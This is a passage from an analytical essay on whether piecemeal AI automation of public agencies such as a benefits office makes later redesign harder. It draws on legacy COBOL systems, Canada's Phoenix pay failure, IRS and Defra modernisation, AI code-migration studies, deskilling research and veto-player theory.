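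New software did not guarantee good service. Florida had stopped using COBOL before the pandemic, and its claimants still faced the very long telephone waits described earlier. COBOL can do anything a modern language can. Navarrete attributes much of the trouble to tangled code that states had repeatedly extended. Programmers had been adding to Wisconsin's system for 50 years, and it had about 8.6 million lines of code. When it rejected more than 250,000 claims in 2020, people had to sort them out by hand, and the state expanded the unit responsible from 16 staff to 140.

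Before the pandemic, the COBOL states had a smaller share of very late payments than other states. Anyone who judged the old systems by their everyday performance would have seen little reason to replace them. Problems appeared only when states had to handle far more claims and change the rules at the same time, and by then it was too late to start rebuilding.

### Were old computers an excuse in Britain?

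Most British welfare benefits were due to rise by 3.1 per cent in April 2022, in line with inflation the previous September, while forecasters expected prices to be about 8 per cent higher than a year before. The chancellor, Rishi Sunak, did not add to the increase, and press reports said that old computer systems had prevented him.

In *IT constraints can shape policy design*, Gemma Tetlow of the Institute for Government, a London think tank, examines this claim and agrees that the limits were real. The state pension, which more than 12 million people receive, was difficult to change more than once a year. Changes to older working-age benefits needed a few months' notice. Universal Credit, a newer benefit on a modern system, could be changed very quickly. When the pandemic began, the government immediately raised Universal Credit by £20 a week but left people on the older benefits without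 a similar increase.

But needing a few months' notice is not a reason to do nothing for a year. Tetlow thinks Sunak left benefits alone because he preferred to, and points out that he went ahead with other measures that were also awkward to carry out. He raised the earnings level at which people start paying National Insurance, although employers needed until July to update their payroll software. He also announced a council tax rebate, although councils had no existing way to send money back to residents.

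In both countries, old systems limited how quickly a government could act and how precisely it could target its help, but they did not stop a government that was willing to wait or accept a cruder policy. They also gave politicians a technical reason for a political choice, and outsiders find such reasons hard to check. A legislature could make them easier to check by having agencies publish, before any crisis, how long it would take to change each benefit.

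### Which of these problems would AI inherit?

Old programming languages are the problem in this record that AI is least likely to repeat. AI can already translate them, and the IRS is using it to convert another old system, which more than 60,000 employees use every day to look up and change tax accounts. Under the agency's "like-to-like" method, the new screens will closely match the old ones and the procedures will stay the same, so staff will need little retraining. This is a sensible way to reduce risk, but it doesn't improve how the agency works.

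Unstable budgets, staff cuts and changes of leadership can spoil any ten-year public project, so they shouldn't count as evidence about automation. They would still hinder anyone trying to redesign an office full of AI tools, and they can encourage more piecemeal substitution. Heckman (2026), in *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*, reports that the IRS's headcount has barely changed this year after it cut more than a quarter of its staff in 2025. An agency in that position has a strong reason to buy whatever helps its remaining staff get through the work, and little time to reconsider how they do it.

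Systems in an institution automated piecemeal would also depend on each other, and some of those dependencies could be harder to deal with. The IRS could test its new engine by checking that its results matched the old ones, because a tax calculation has a right answer. In the benefits office, recommending whether to approve a claim requires judgement, so a better tool should sometimes give a different recommendation from the one it replaces. Somebody would have to review the differences and decide which tool was right.

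The IRS could also recover its rules by reading the old program line by line. A tool that has learned from thousands of past decisions doesn't contain written rules that someone could read this way. The office would have to go back to the law and its own written policies, which may not explain how adjudicators decided the difficult cases.

But AI tools may never get as old as the master file, because models improve so quickly that an agency might replace them every few years. That would give the agency regular practice at switching, which would help most if it also reviewed how the tools pass information to one another. Otherwise, the benefits office could replace all five tools several times and still be using the chatbot's nine codes for leaving a job.

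## Where does the knowledge needed for a redesign go?

When the IRS rewrote part of its master file, retired employees came back to help explain the old program. The benefits office may one day need similar help from the clerks and adjudicators who left when the five tools took over their work. How much their departure matters depends on what they knew and whether anyone else knows it.

### What staff know

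A clerk may know how to do a task, such as checking a payslip, how the office as a whole fits together (architectural knowledge), or why a particular rule or step exists. People often have one of these kinds of knowledge without the others. For example, a new employee can check payslips well without knowing who uses the result.

Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, distinguished architectural knowledge from knowledge of the parts to explain why good manufacturers sometimes fail at what look like small changes. A company that makes ceiling fans knows about blades and motors. A portable fan has much the same parts, but its motor sits in the room beside the blade, so the size, weight and noise of each part affect the others in new ways. Because of these new interactions, the company could make a bad portable fan even if it were expert in every part.

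Companies also tend to stop thinking about architecture once a design has settled. Their knowledge of it passes into habits, such as which engineers meet every week and which fixes they try first. Henderson and Clark describe a carmaker whose engineers designed a bonnet in a new, lighter steel using methods that had always worked with ordinary steel, "although no one knew quite why". The bonnet shook when the engine ran.

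The benefits office could lose this kind of knowledge without noticing or recording the loss. Suppose the heads of intake and eligibility meet every Monday to go through odd claims. Once the chatbot starts producing tidy forms, the meeting seems pointless, and they cancel it.

Old architectural knowledge can also get in the way. Henderson and Clark studied the makers of machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon, using records of every development project from 1962 to 1986 and interviews with more than a hundred people. The arrangement of the parts changed four times, and each time a newcomer took the lead. A redesigner might also do better without the benefits office's old habits, but would have to keep the old office running during the redesign, a burden the newcomers didn't have when they built their own factories.

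### A letter that one clerk waives

Suppose the document check requires every claimant to supply a letter from their last employer giving the date the job ended. For 15 years, one clerk has waived the letter for cannery workers. The canneries close each October and their offices stay shut until spring, so nobody is there to sign it. She knows the letter exists to stop people claiming while they still have a job. She also knows each cannery sends the payment unit a closing notice, which gives the same date.

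This would be very useful to someone planning the redesign around tax records. The clerk has in effect been testing the redesign on a small scale for 15 years, and the experience suggests that the office can do without the letter whenever another record shows when a job ended.

What remains of this after she leaves depends on how the office automates her work:

| How the office builds the tool | Does it waive the letter? | Does anyone know why? | How a mistake would come to light |
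|---|---|---|---|
| From the manual | No | No | Cannery workers complain within weeks |
| From past decisions | Probably | No | An audit finds wrong payments, perhaps years later |
| After interviewing the clerk | Yes, if she mentions it | Yes, if somebody keeps the notes | Staff can review the waiver when circumstances change |

The manual lists no exception for canneries, so a tool built from it would delay hundreds of claims every autumn. The delays would be hard on the workers, but at least the fault would be obvious, and someone might call the retired clerk.

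A tool trained on past decisions would probably copy the waiver. If the payment unit then stopped collecting closing notices because its new software didn't use them, the clerk would hear about it and start asking for letters again. The tool would keep waiving the letters, and the office would pay some people who were still working. A buyer who tested both tools on old claims would prefer the one trained on past decisions because it matches the clerk's decisions better, even though it is the one that hides the missing knowledge.

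Interviews could preserve the practice, the reason for it and its connection with the payment unit. But a clerk with 15 years' experience may make dozens of exceptions that she no longer thinks of as exceptions, and she may not know who relies on her. The appeals office, for example, might have learned to treat a missing letter as a sign that the employer is not contesting the claim.

A week of interviews would still cost little compared with the software. But the head of document check would pay for it, and the benefit would go to whoever tries to redesign the office ten years later.

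### Can people write down what they know?

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur doubted that interviews or documents could ever be enough. His paper *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) argued that the main product of programming is the understanding in the programmers' heads, which he called a theory. Someone who has the theory of a program can explain how each part relates to the outside world and why it is the way it is, and can see how to change the program without spoiling it.

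His main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. One team had written a good compiler, and another team wanted to extend it. The second team had the full code with notes, long written discussions of the design, and access to the original programmers. Even so, several of its proposed additions ignored what the existing structure could already do and would have wrecked its simplicity. The original team spotted these mistakes instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without that help. About ten years later, the original structure was still visible, but a mass of additions had made it useless.

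Naur called a program dead once the team that understood it had broken up. A dead program can still produce useful results, and people notice the problem only when someone asks for a change that nobody can make intelligently. Something similar happened to the state unemployment systems that worked well enough until 2020.

He thought it "strictly impossible" to recover a program's theory from documents alone. He described only two cases in any detail, too few to support a claim that strong. The IRS recovered the rules in its old code, though with help from retired staff, and AI can now do some of this work. He argued that understanding a program means seeing which new situations resemble old ones, and that nobody can reduce this to rules. That may be right, but people can pass on a good deal through examples.

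Naur recommended that a new team throw a dead program away and solve the problem afresh, which he expected to cost no more than reviving it, and perhaps less. If he was right, losing the people who understood a system makes it harder to modify than to replace. But the new team still has to find out what the system is supposed to do, which in the benefits office includes paying cannery workers in November.

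### Did anyone ever know it all?

Nobody in the benefits office ever knew all the exceptions the clerks made. The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) made a much broader version of this point in arguing against central planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. He wrote that the knowledge an economy runs on exists only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" held by separate people. Much of it concerns particular times and places, such as which ships are about to sail half empty. A planner cannot collect it as statistics, because statistics lump together things whose differences matter for a particular decision.

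If Hayek is right, it is misleading to say that automation destroys the knowledge a redesigner had. No redesigner ever had it.

But a redesigner does not need to hold all the knowledge if the people who do are available. Hayek wrote that others can use such knowledge if they leave the decision to the person who has it or get that person's active cooperation. While the clerk is still at her desk, a redesign team can show her its plan and wait for her to object. This probably works better than asking her to list everything she knows. Naur's original programmers could likewise spot a bad proposal at once, although their documents had not prevented it. After the clerk leaves, the team can no longer consult her in either way.

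Hayek's solution for the economy was the price system. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people use less of it without needing to know why. The units of a benefits office don't trade at prices, so staff in document check can't learn from a price change that the closing notices have stopped. The office's knowledge was always scattered, and people gather it by talking to each other. Automation could make this much harder.

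### From clerks to system designers

Some of what the clerks knew may turn up elsewhere in the organisation. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how the Dutch student grants agency automated its work over about three decades. Officials originally decided each case themselves and knew most of the students. They sometimes used this freedom badly. They could award a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and one head of department decided that a student he had seen arriving by car could pay for his own education.

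In the mid-1960s the agency began using computers to store records and print decisions. Printing decisions from a template required fixed categories, and fixed categories required a standard way of assessing students. Once the assessment was standard, the agency knew which facts it needed, so it could standardise the application form as well. Automating one step had forced it to change the steps before it. By the early 1980s officials did little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. After a new law in 1986, a person assessed an application only if the student objected. Politicians had approved the budgets and rule changes along the way, but Bovens and Zouridis found that nobody had openly debated whether the overall change was a good idea.

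They argue that discretion had moved from the officials to the people who designed the system. Before a computer can apply a vague phrase in a law, somebody has to decide what it means, and that decision then settles thousands of cases. The student grant software contained one such interpretation, of the rules on travel expenses, which a court rejected.

This is partly good news for a future redesigner. System designers are paid to know how the parts connect, and a small team of them is easier to consult than hundreds of clerks. In about 1996 the Dutch agency decided to redesign its separate computer systems, and by 2002 it was building a single system that could draw on income data from the tax authority. The benefits office needs a similar redesign, and 30 years of gradual automation had not prevented the Dutch agency from attempting one.

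But system designers are less likely to know about the canneries. The agency's managers said it had become so absorbed in processing forms that it served students badly. Bovens and Zouridis also studied Dutch traffic fines, where a prosecutor could once reduce a fine if the driver showed that a road sign had been missing. After automation, the law no longer allowed this. Drivers therefore had less reason to report missing signs, and the authorities lost one way of learning about them.

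Bovens and Zouridis suggest panels of service users and hardship clauses, which let officials depart from a rule when the result is plainly unfair. Both would also alert somebody to unusual cases, so the organisation could relearn some of what its clerks used to know. This works best if the designers are employees, because the office may have to pay to ask a vendor's designers anything.

### Canada's Phoenix pay system

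Canada's federal government removed many of the people who knew how its payroll worked before it had a working replacement. In 2009 it set out to replace a 40-year-old system that paid 290,000 employees in 101 departments and agencies. The plan was to install new software, Phoenix, and move the payroll work of 46 departments to a single Pay Centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. This was a redesign rather than a piecemeal substitution, because it changed the software, the location and the division of work together.

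The work depended on pay advisers, who entered changes in employees' pay, answered their questions and corrected mistakes. According to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018), the government abolished about 1,200 adviser posts in the 46 departments and replaced them with 460 at the Pay Centre. It expected to save about C$70 million a year, mostly because each adviser would handle more employees' files:

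| Situation | Files per adviser |
|---|---|
| In the departments, with the old software | 184 |
| At the Pay Centre with the old software, as planned | 200 |
| At the Pay Centre with the old software, in July 2015 | about 150 |
| At the Pay Centre with Phoenix, as planned | 400 |

The fall from 184 files to 150 happened before Phoenix was running, so the new software did not cause it. The auditors attributed it largely to a lack of training and experience, since many of the old advisers had not moved to Miramichi. The drop of nearly a fifth is a rough measure of what their experience was worth, though moving the work probably also caused some disruption.

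At 150 files each, 460 advisers could manage 69,000 files, but they already had 92,000. The project's managers knew this, yet they transferred another 92,000 files without hiring more advisers or lowering their expectations.

They also made little use of the knowledge that remained in the departments. Phoenix had to apply more than 80,000 pay rules and exchange data with 34 personnel systems. The auditors found that the department in charge did not ask other departments about their experience with complicated pay requests or let them check the full list of Phoenix's planned functions. When IBM estimated that the software would cost C$274 million, against an approved budget of C$155 million, the managers removed or postponed more than 100 functions, including the processing of retroactive pay. They cancelled the only pilot because the software had serious defects and they had no time to reschedule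 it. Shortly before the launch in February 2016, consultants recommended starting with a few departments that had simple payrolls and running the old system alongside Phoenix. The managers went ahead without considering this advice.

The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017) reports that the Pay Centre had 95,600 unprocessed pay requests just before the launch and 494,500 in June 2017. About 51 per cent of employees had an error in their pay on one payday that April, and the unresolved errors added up to more than C$520 million. A senior official said in June 2025 that fixing the problems had cost more than C$5 billion, according to *Auditor General to probe federal pay system modernisation*, an article by the payroll trade body GPA. That is about 70 years of the promised savings.

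The missing advisers were only part of the cause. Pay errors increased across all departments, including the 55 of 101 that had kept their own advisers, about 800 people in all. The auditors put most of the blame on management, calling Phoenix "an incomprehensible failure of project management and oversight". Phoenix is still strong evidence that a redesigner with authority and money can fail partly for lack of knowledge. It is weaker evidence that piecemeal automation destroys that knowledge, because here a redesign destroyed it deliberately to save money.

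### Replacing Phoenix

The government chose Dayforce to replace Phoenix, under a ten-year contract worth almost C$351 million. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Opportunity to address risks before launching the government's new pay system* gives a preliminary estimate of over C$4.2 billion for the whole project, excluding some important costs of moving departments to the new system. The government had planned to finish by 2034 but has since cut three years from the schedule, which the auditors warn could add risks.

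The Canadian government has learned some lessons, and in November 2025 it began calculating pay in both systems and comparing the results, according to the Government of Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* (2025). It planned a larger comparison for April to June 2026. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay*, last updated in August 2026, says the department was finishing the design and had not yet begun the rollout. In March 2026, the Pay Centre's backlog was 65 per cent below its peak, according to the Government of Canada's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026).

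The pay rules have been harder to deal with. The new system has to apply almost 150 collective agreements (Government of Canada, 2025). GPA's *Phoenix backlog must be cleared to avoid old errors infecting new system* reports that the auditors found "slow progress" on simplifying the rules, so the government is customising Dayforce to work with the rules as they are. This includes three special applications that will cost about C$4 million a year. The choice is understandable, because removing a rule safely requires knowing why it exists and negotiating with whoever benefits from it, while copying it into new software requires neither. But the government will have replaced its pay software twice and kept much of the complexity that made the job difficult.

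### General Motors and its robots

General Motors seems to have had a similar problem in its factories. In the 1980s its chief executive, Roger Smith, spent heavily on robots to compete with Asian carmakers. Repenning and Kieffer (2025) recall in *A case study to consider for AI adoption* that the robots sometimes painted each other instead of the cars, or welded doors shut, and that the automated factories struggled to match the productivity of those run by people.

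Their explanation is that every process in a car plant combines official procedures with many small adjustments by the workers, most of which even their immediate supervisors don't see. For example, a worker might hold a panel at a slight angle because it always arrives a little bent, and an engineer who programmed a robot from the official procedure would leave this out. Toyota instead chose particular jobs that were dangerous or exhausting, tried robots on those, and used what it learned to plan the next round.

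This is a short commentary by two management teachers who recommend small experiments, so it should not carry much weight. Robots that paint each other could just be badly programmed. Repenning and Kieffer also point out that robots now do most car assembly, which suggests that manufacturers eventually recovered the missing knowledge or redesigned the work so they no longer needed it.

### Do people who stay lose their skills?

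Knowledge can also fade among people who keep their jobs but hand part of the work to AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients in the three months before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients in the three months after.

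A fall of six percentage points is worrying, because a missed adenoma can become a cancer. But the study was observational, so something else may have changed between the two periods. The centres did considerably more colonoscopies in the second, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Three months is also a surprisingly short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, and perhaps they had only become less attentive when the AI was off.

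*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) gives firmer evidence about learning, from a randomised experiment with 52 mostly junior software engineers. They completed a task using a code library that was new to them, and half could use an AI assistant. In a quiz immediately afterwards, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors. The AI group finished the task about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. How people used the assistant seemed to matter, since those who asked it to explain things did much better on the quiz than those who simply had it write the code. However, the engineers chose how to use it, so the more curious ones might have scored well anyway.

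These studies measure skill at a task rather than understanding of a whole system, and the two need not decline together. A doctor who spots fewer adenomas may know as well as ever how the clinic, the laboratory and the patient's family doctor depend on one another. A clerk who no longer has to check payslips might even have time to learn what the payment unit does with them.

An agency could test this directly. Before automating a unit, it could ask the unit's staff which other units each of ten possible changes would affect, such as dropping the employer's letter, and why. Two years later, it could ask whoever runs the work the same questions, then compare both sets of answers with what happened when the agency made some of those changes. The first round would take only a few afternoons, but the agency would have to do it before the clerks left.

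## Can AI make a redesign easier?

AI is good at much of the work that a redesign requires, and this is probably the strongest objection to the worry about piecemeal automation, which assumes that an office gets harder to redesign as it buys more tools. By late 2026, AI agents, which use a language model to carry out a job in many steps, can read a large program, change it, run it and fix their own mistakes. They often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. If they can also rebuild whole systems cheaply, an office that automates now may find a redesign easier in ten years than it would today.

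In the earlier example with invented figures, the automated benefits office was worth 14, while the redesigned office was worth 20 less a changeover cost of 8. The redesign becomes worthwhile if AI brings that cost below 6. Suppose software accounts for half of the cost, and AI makes the software 80 per cent cheaper. The changeover then costs 4.8, and the redesign is worth 15.2, which is more than 14. But if software accounts for only a quarter of the cost, the changeover still costs 6.4, and the redesign is worth only 13.6. Even if that software were free, the redesign would be worth no more than the automated office. The objection therefore depends on how much of a redesign is software work, as well as on how well AI does it.

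### How AI replaces an old program

To replace an old program safely, a team works out what rules the program follows, writes tests based on past cases, and translates or rewrites the code. The team then runs the old and new versions side by side, compares the results, and switches over.

The UK's environment department, Defra, now gives AI much of the early work, using a method described in its *Process Overview*. Staff collect the old system's source code, screenshots and recorded interviews with people who know the system. Four AI agents analyse different aspects of the material, and a fifth combines their findings into a description of what the system does. Once people have approved the description, an agent builds the new application feature by feature and tests each piece.

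The best measurement of how much an agent misses when it reads and translates old code comes from *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (Alves, Politowski and Montandon, 2026). The study tested Anthropic's Claude Code on a Brazilian company's software for managing shopping malls. The agent moved 12 features from Visual Basic 6, which Microsoft stopped supporting in 2008, to a modern language, with one instruction per feature and no further human help. Alves, who maintains the old software, had listed 331 rules and database operations in it, and checked how many the new version reproduced.

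| Complexity of the feature | Number of features | Rules and operations reproduced | Average cost of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 | 92% | $1.66 |
| Medium | 4 | 81% | $4.97 |
| High | 2 | 47% | $10.23 |

The whole job took 59 minutes and cost about $50. The agent reproduced 70 per cent of the items. It got 100 wrong, 94 of them because it had left them out. For example, when a large purchase needed approval, the old software emailed the managers responsible and kept the request pending until they approved it. The new version created the request but sent no emails.

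The organisation of the code mattered as well as its size. A simple screen for managing brand names lost a third of its rules because earlier programmers had scattered them around the code, while a much longer feature for negotiating prices kept 92 per cent because its rules were in one place. This is discouraging for old government systems, which programmers have often extended for decades. Wisconsin's unemployment system is also nearly 240 times as long as the 12 features combined.

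These results probably underestimate what a careful team could do now. Only two features were highly complex, the model dates from early 2026, and nobody asked the agent to recheck its work for omissions. Alves and colleagues cite earlier research in which human feedback between rounds made translations much more accurate.

Tests can catch many omissions. The benefits office could run old claims through the new program and compare each result with the original decision. AI can write and run such tests cheaply, which matters because it takes many claims to catch a missing rule that is rarely used. If a rule affects one claim in 10,000, a random sample of 10,000 claims has a 37 per cent chance of including no claim that the rule affects. With 50,000 claims, the chance falls below 1 per cent. Old claims cannot test a rule for an emergency that has not happened yet, so the team also needs invented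 cases.

Proving that a translation matches the original would be better than testing it, but *Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (2025) points out that no method can decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two behave identically. Teams can still compare a translation with a known correct version, or ask human experts or another AI to judge it. Proof is still possible for some code. *IRONPROOF* (2026) describes a tool that translates COBOL into Python by fixed rules, uses a mathematical solver to check that the two versions match, and has a language model correct errors. Its developers have not yet compared it with commercial tools.

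AI can also help with the later steps, such as by sorting thousands of mismatches by probable cause, but researchers have mostly measured code translation. Running the old and new systems side by side is also hard to speed up. The IRS could not have tested its new tax engine on the busiest weeks of a filing season before those weeks arrived, no matter how quickly the code was written.

### Plans and finished work

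Britain's Department for Work and Pensions completed one of the largest system conversions by any government without today's AI agents. DWP Digital's *Completing our VME-R programme* (2021) describes how the department moved 11 benefit systems, with about 26 million lines of code, onto modern equipment. After earlier attempts failed, it began with one of its smallest systems in 2016 and left the largest until it had more experience. It finished in March 2021 without losing a day of processing, although at one point it had to move about 6.3 billion rows of data in under 24 hours.

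The conversion was mostly like for like, but it made later changes easier. The department used to plan two major releases a year for each system, but it had made more than 800 updates in the previous year. This kind of conversion was already possible without AI, though AI could make it much cheaper than a five-year project involving more than 200 people.

The British government has some early evidence that AI can make a redesign easier. Emran Mian, the top civil servant at the technology department, told Parliament in May 2026 that a pilot of AI tools at Defra had done nine months of work in four weeks, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026). Defra then carried on without the technology department's help, and four more public bodies began pilots. The reported speedup is nearly tenfold, but it relies on an estimate of how long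 the work would otherwise have taken, and it doesn't show how many rules the AI left out.

An older trial produced a much smaller gain. *Government coders using AI to each save 28 days a year* reports that more than 1,000 government programmers and engineers tried AI coding assistants and saved almost an hour a day each. They used only 15 per cent of the AI's code without editing it, according to Greenberg's *UK Gov AI Trial*. Those assistants mostly drafted and reviewed code for people who did the rest, so the trial is a poor guide to what agents can do.

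Nobody can say how much of the British government's old software AI has replaced. In April 2026, a minister called the AI pilots "extremely successful" in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). She also said the government had no full account of which old systems departments had fixed, because it had suspended its reporting on them in 2025 to reduce the departments' burden. The government does seem to take the problem seriously. Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid 'strategic changes' to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026) reports that the technology department closed some of its other AI pilots to speed up this work.

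In the United States, the most ambitious projects are still plans. The Social Security Administration had more than 60 million lines of COBOL in 2016, according to Reader Supported News' *DOGE Plans to Rebuild SSA Codebase in Months*. Xataka On's *The U.S. Social Security Code Base Is at Risk* says that in 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) set out to move all of the agency's systems off COBOL "in months". Slashdot's *AI Tackles Aging COBOL Systems as Legacy Code Expertise Dwindles* mentions a slower plan for a three-year, $1 billion upgrade assisted by AI.

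The agency's commissioner reported its achievements to Congress in June 2026, in *Statement for the Record* (Bisignano, 2026). They included shorter telephone waits, a website that no longer closed for 29 hours a week, and a 32 per cent cut in the backlog of disability claims. He did not mention replacing COBOL. Some work may be under way, but he was claiming the best year in the agency's history and would very likely have mentioned a finished replacement. Current and former staff quoted in beSpacific's *The Untold Saga of What Happened When DOGE Stormed Social Security* thought DOGE had missed a chance to modernise the old software.

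The IRS has got further. It has used AI to improve the code of its new tax engine and is converting another old system. Outsiders know little about how it checks this work. Eleven members of Congress wrote to ask which parts of the master file the agency was using AI on, who approved the code and how staff tested it (Moore and DelBene, 2025).

Their letter also describes a briefing where DOGE staff were excited about using AI on old systems, and congressional staff heard that the IRS was giving up on modernising its old code and would maintain it instead. The new engine went live anyway, but the briefing suggests a weakness in the objection, which is that AI can also make an old system cheaper to keep. If AI cut the changeover cost in the benefits office from 8 to 5, the redesign would be worth 15. But if AI also raised the value of the existing office from 14 to 16, the office would still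 be right not to redesign.

### What the code does not contain

Even a perfect translation would reproduce the old office's procedures in a new programming language. Mian warned Parliament that the government's scores for how bad an old system is do not reliably show where staff waste the most effort on workarounds and duplicated tasks. A department could therefore use AI to fix its worst software without improving the work that is most badly organised.

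The code also seldom explains why a rule exists. An agent reading the benefits office's software would find the rule about the employer's letter but probably not the reason for it. The reason might be in old laws, memos or meeting notes, and AI can search 40 years of those in an afternoon, which no redesign team could do before. This makes some lost knowledge much easier to recover, provided someone wrote it down.

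AI can also mistake a deliberate oddity for an error. Defra's *Lessons Learned* describes a project in which some tables in an old database intentionally had no column of identification numbers. The AI assistant added the columns because most databases have them. The team was able to fix this with a stricter instruction only because somebody knew the original was right.

Some practices aren't in the code, like the clerk's habit of waiving the letter for cannery workers. Pirt (2026) argues in *The hidden challenge in legacy modernisation isn't the legacy code* that success still depends on understanding the people and processes around a system. He works for a company that sells this kind of help, but Defra's requirement for interviews as well as source code supports his point. AI could make the interviews cheaper too, so that an office could interview every clerk instead of a few, and use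 AI to find where their accounts conflict.

A team can sometimes redesign part of a system without knowing how the old version worked. When the Department for Work and Pensions converted its pensions system, nobody was left who understood how it processed payments in batches, so the team redesigned that part completely. They could do this because its purpose was clear and they could check whether pensioners received the right amounts. Decisions that need judgement, such as whether somebody had a good reason to leave a job, are harder to rebuild this way.

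Getting agreement and authority is even less of a software problem. An AI could run last year's claims through three possible designs and estimate who would be paid sooner and who would be refused under each. Those estimates would better inform the debate and might persuade the tax authority to share its records. But the legislature would still have to decide whether faster payments justify more mistakes, and the tax authority could still refuse to share its records.

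### Would AI leave a better record?

The clerk left no record of why she waived the letter. If an AI tool had done her job, the office could have kept a log of every claim, including the information the tool was given and its recommendation. Someone searching that log might notice that cannery workers never supply letters in winter, a pattern that would be very hard to find in paper files.

Besides a log, Defra's method of rebuilding software should leave a description of the old system, which people have to approve, and a specification for each new feature. Defra's *What is LAP?* adds that the description should explain why the old application works as it does, drawing on interviews with staff. If teams keep the description and specifications up to date, the next redesigner will have a much better starting point than most offices have had.

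Logs are less useful for finding out the reasons for decisions, since a tool trained on the clerk's decisions would record each waiver but not why it was safe. When asked to explain a decision, the tool may produce a sensible explanation that has little to do with how it reached that decision. The vendor may also own the logs, or delete them when the contract ends. AI would probably leave a better record of what an office did, but the office would have to record the reasons deliberately.

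### What if only AI understands the new system?

AI could redesign an office well and still leave nobody who understands the result. The office could then redesign itself again only with AI's help. This dependence need not be a problem. Programmers have relied on compilers for decades without reading the instructions they produce, because a compiler follows fixed rules and a programmer who distrusts one can use another.

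Relying on AI could make some options viable that used to look foolish. The IRS once rejected an automatic conversion of its old code because no ordinary programmer could have maintained the result. An AI agent might now be able to maintain it, which makes this quicker method more attractive, provided the IRS can always get a capable agent.

Relying on AI to change an office's system becomes dangerous if only one company's AI can do the work, because that company can then raise its price or withdraw the product. The danger is greater if the office has no other way to change the system and might need to do so in an emergency, as state unemployment offices did in 2020.

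Whether anyone can spot the AI's mistakes also matters. In the shopping mall study, people knew that 100 items were missing or wrong because Alves had gone through the old code and listed what should be there. A second engineer independently checked the 160 business rules and agreed with him on 149. An office without such people could ask another AI to make the list, but a similar model might overlook the same scattered rules.

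Public agencies can lose these people quickly, as the IRS did in 2025. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted 126 active uses of AI at the IRS and told the agency to address gaps in its staff's skills. According to FedScoop, GAO warned that the IRS may not have enough people to support its AI and oversee each use.

The office's staff need to know what the system is for, which cases it must get right and how to check them, but they don't need to understand every line of code. An office could test this once a year by giving its code and records to a rival company's agent and asking for one small change, such as a tenth code for leaving a job. People who know benefits law would then check the results on real claims. At the prices in the shopping mall study, the AI would cost a few dollars, and nearly all the other expense would be staff time. If the rival's agent failed, or nobody in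 the office could tell whether it had succeeded, the office would find out while it still had time to act.

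## Who has the authority to redesign a public institution?

Cheaper software would make it easier to redesign the benefits office, but would not give anyone the authority to do so. Six kinds of actor might attempt it. This table is a rough guide to what each usually has in countries such as Britain and the United States.

| Actor | Authority | Knowledge of how the parts fit | Money and staff | Can it keep the service running? |
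|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Can change laws and budgets | Little | Money, but few staff | No |
| Head of government | Can reorganise ministries | Little | Some money, very little time | Only through departments |
| Finance ministry | Can refuse money | Knows costs better than procedures | Money, but few specialists | No |
| Department | Covers most of its own units | The most, though scattered | Staff, but unreliable budgets | Yes |
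| Central digital unit | Mostly advice and standards | Good on software, weaker on each service | Specialists, but little money | Only services it runs itself |
| Large supplier | Whatever its contract allows | Good on its own products | Staff, if somebody pays | Only its own products |

A legislature has the widest authority, but it depends on others to do the work it orders. In 2014 Congress passed a law, FITARA, that required OMB and federal agencies to review their technology projects every year. In *IT Portfolio Management* (2024), GAO found that none of 24 agencies fully met the requirements.

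A finance ministry's main power is to refuse funding. According to the UK government's 2025 review of its digital services, the Treasury usually plans spending one to three years ahead, which favours projects with quick and predictable savings. The review also describes officials having to get a technology board's approval for a £90 software licence, a kind of check that might stop a bad purchase but can't improve how an office works.

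A department knows most about its services and already runs them, but its ability to redesign them is limited. Its ministers keep giving it new work. Half of those who answered the review's survey said that money for fixing old systems frequently went to something else. One health service leader complained that whenever managers reconsidered their priorities, "they always end up deprioritising the 'fix the stack' work". Departments also don't fully control their own organisations. Defra reported that some of its agencies regard their data as their own property and resist sharing it.

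A large supplier has staff and may outlast several ministers. If one company ran all five of the benefits office's tools, it might learn how they fit together better than anyone in the office. But it would have little reason to propose a design that needed only two of the tools.

### When several actors have to agree

If no single actor has enough authority, several have to agree. In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis calls an actor a veto player if a change needs its agreement. Presidents, chambers of parliament and parties in a coalition government can all be veto players. Tsebelis showed that adding one never makes more changes possible and often makes fewer possible, especially if the new player wants something very different from the others.

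Suppose the benefits office now pays 20 per cent of claims automatically, without a person looking at them. The governor and the legislature each have a preferred percentage and will accept any change that brings the office closer to it. The governor prefers 60, so she will accept anything between 20 and 100. The legislature prefers 40, so it will accept anything between 20 and 60. Together they can agree on any figure between 20 and 60.

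If a federal department must also agree, the result depends on what it wants:

| Federal department's favourite figure | What it will accept | What all three will accept |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 to 80 | 20 to 60 |
| 25 | 20 to 30 | 20 to 30 |
| 10 | 0 to 20 | No change |

A department that favours 50 makes no difference, because its view lies between those of the other two, but one that favours 10 blocks everything. The outcome also depends on who makes the proposal. If the department favours 25, the governor would propose 30 and the department 25, and either would pass.

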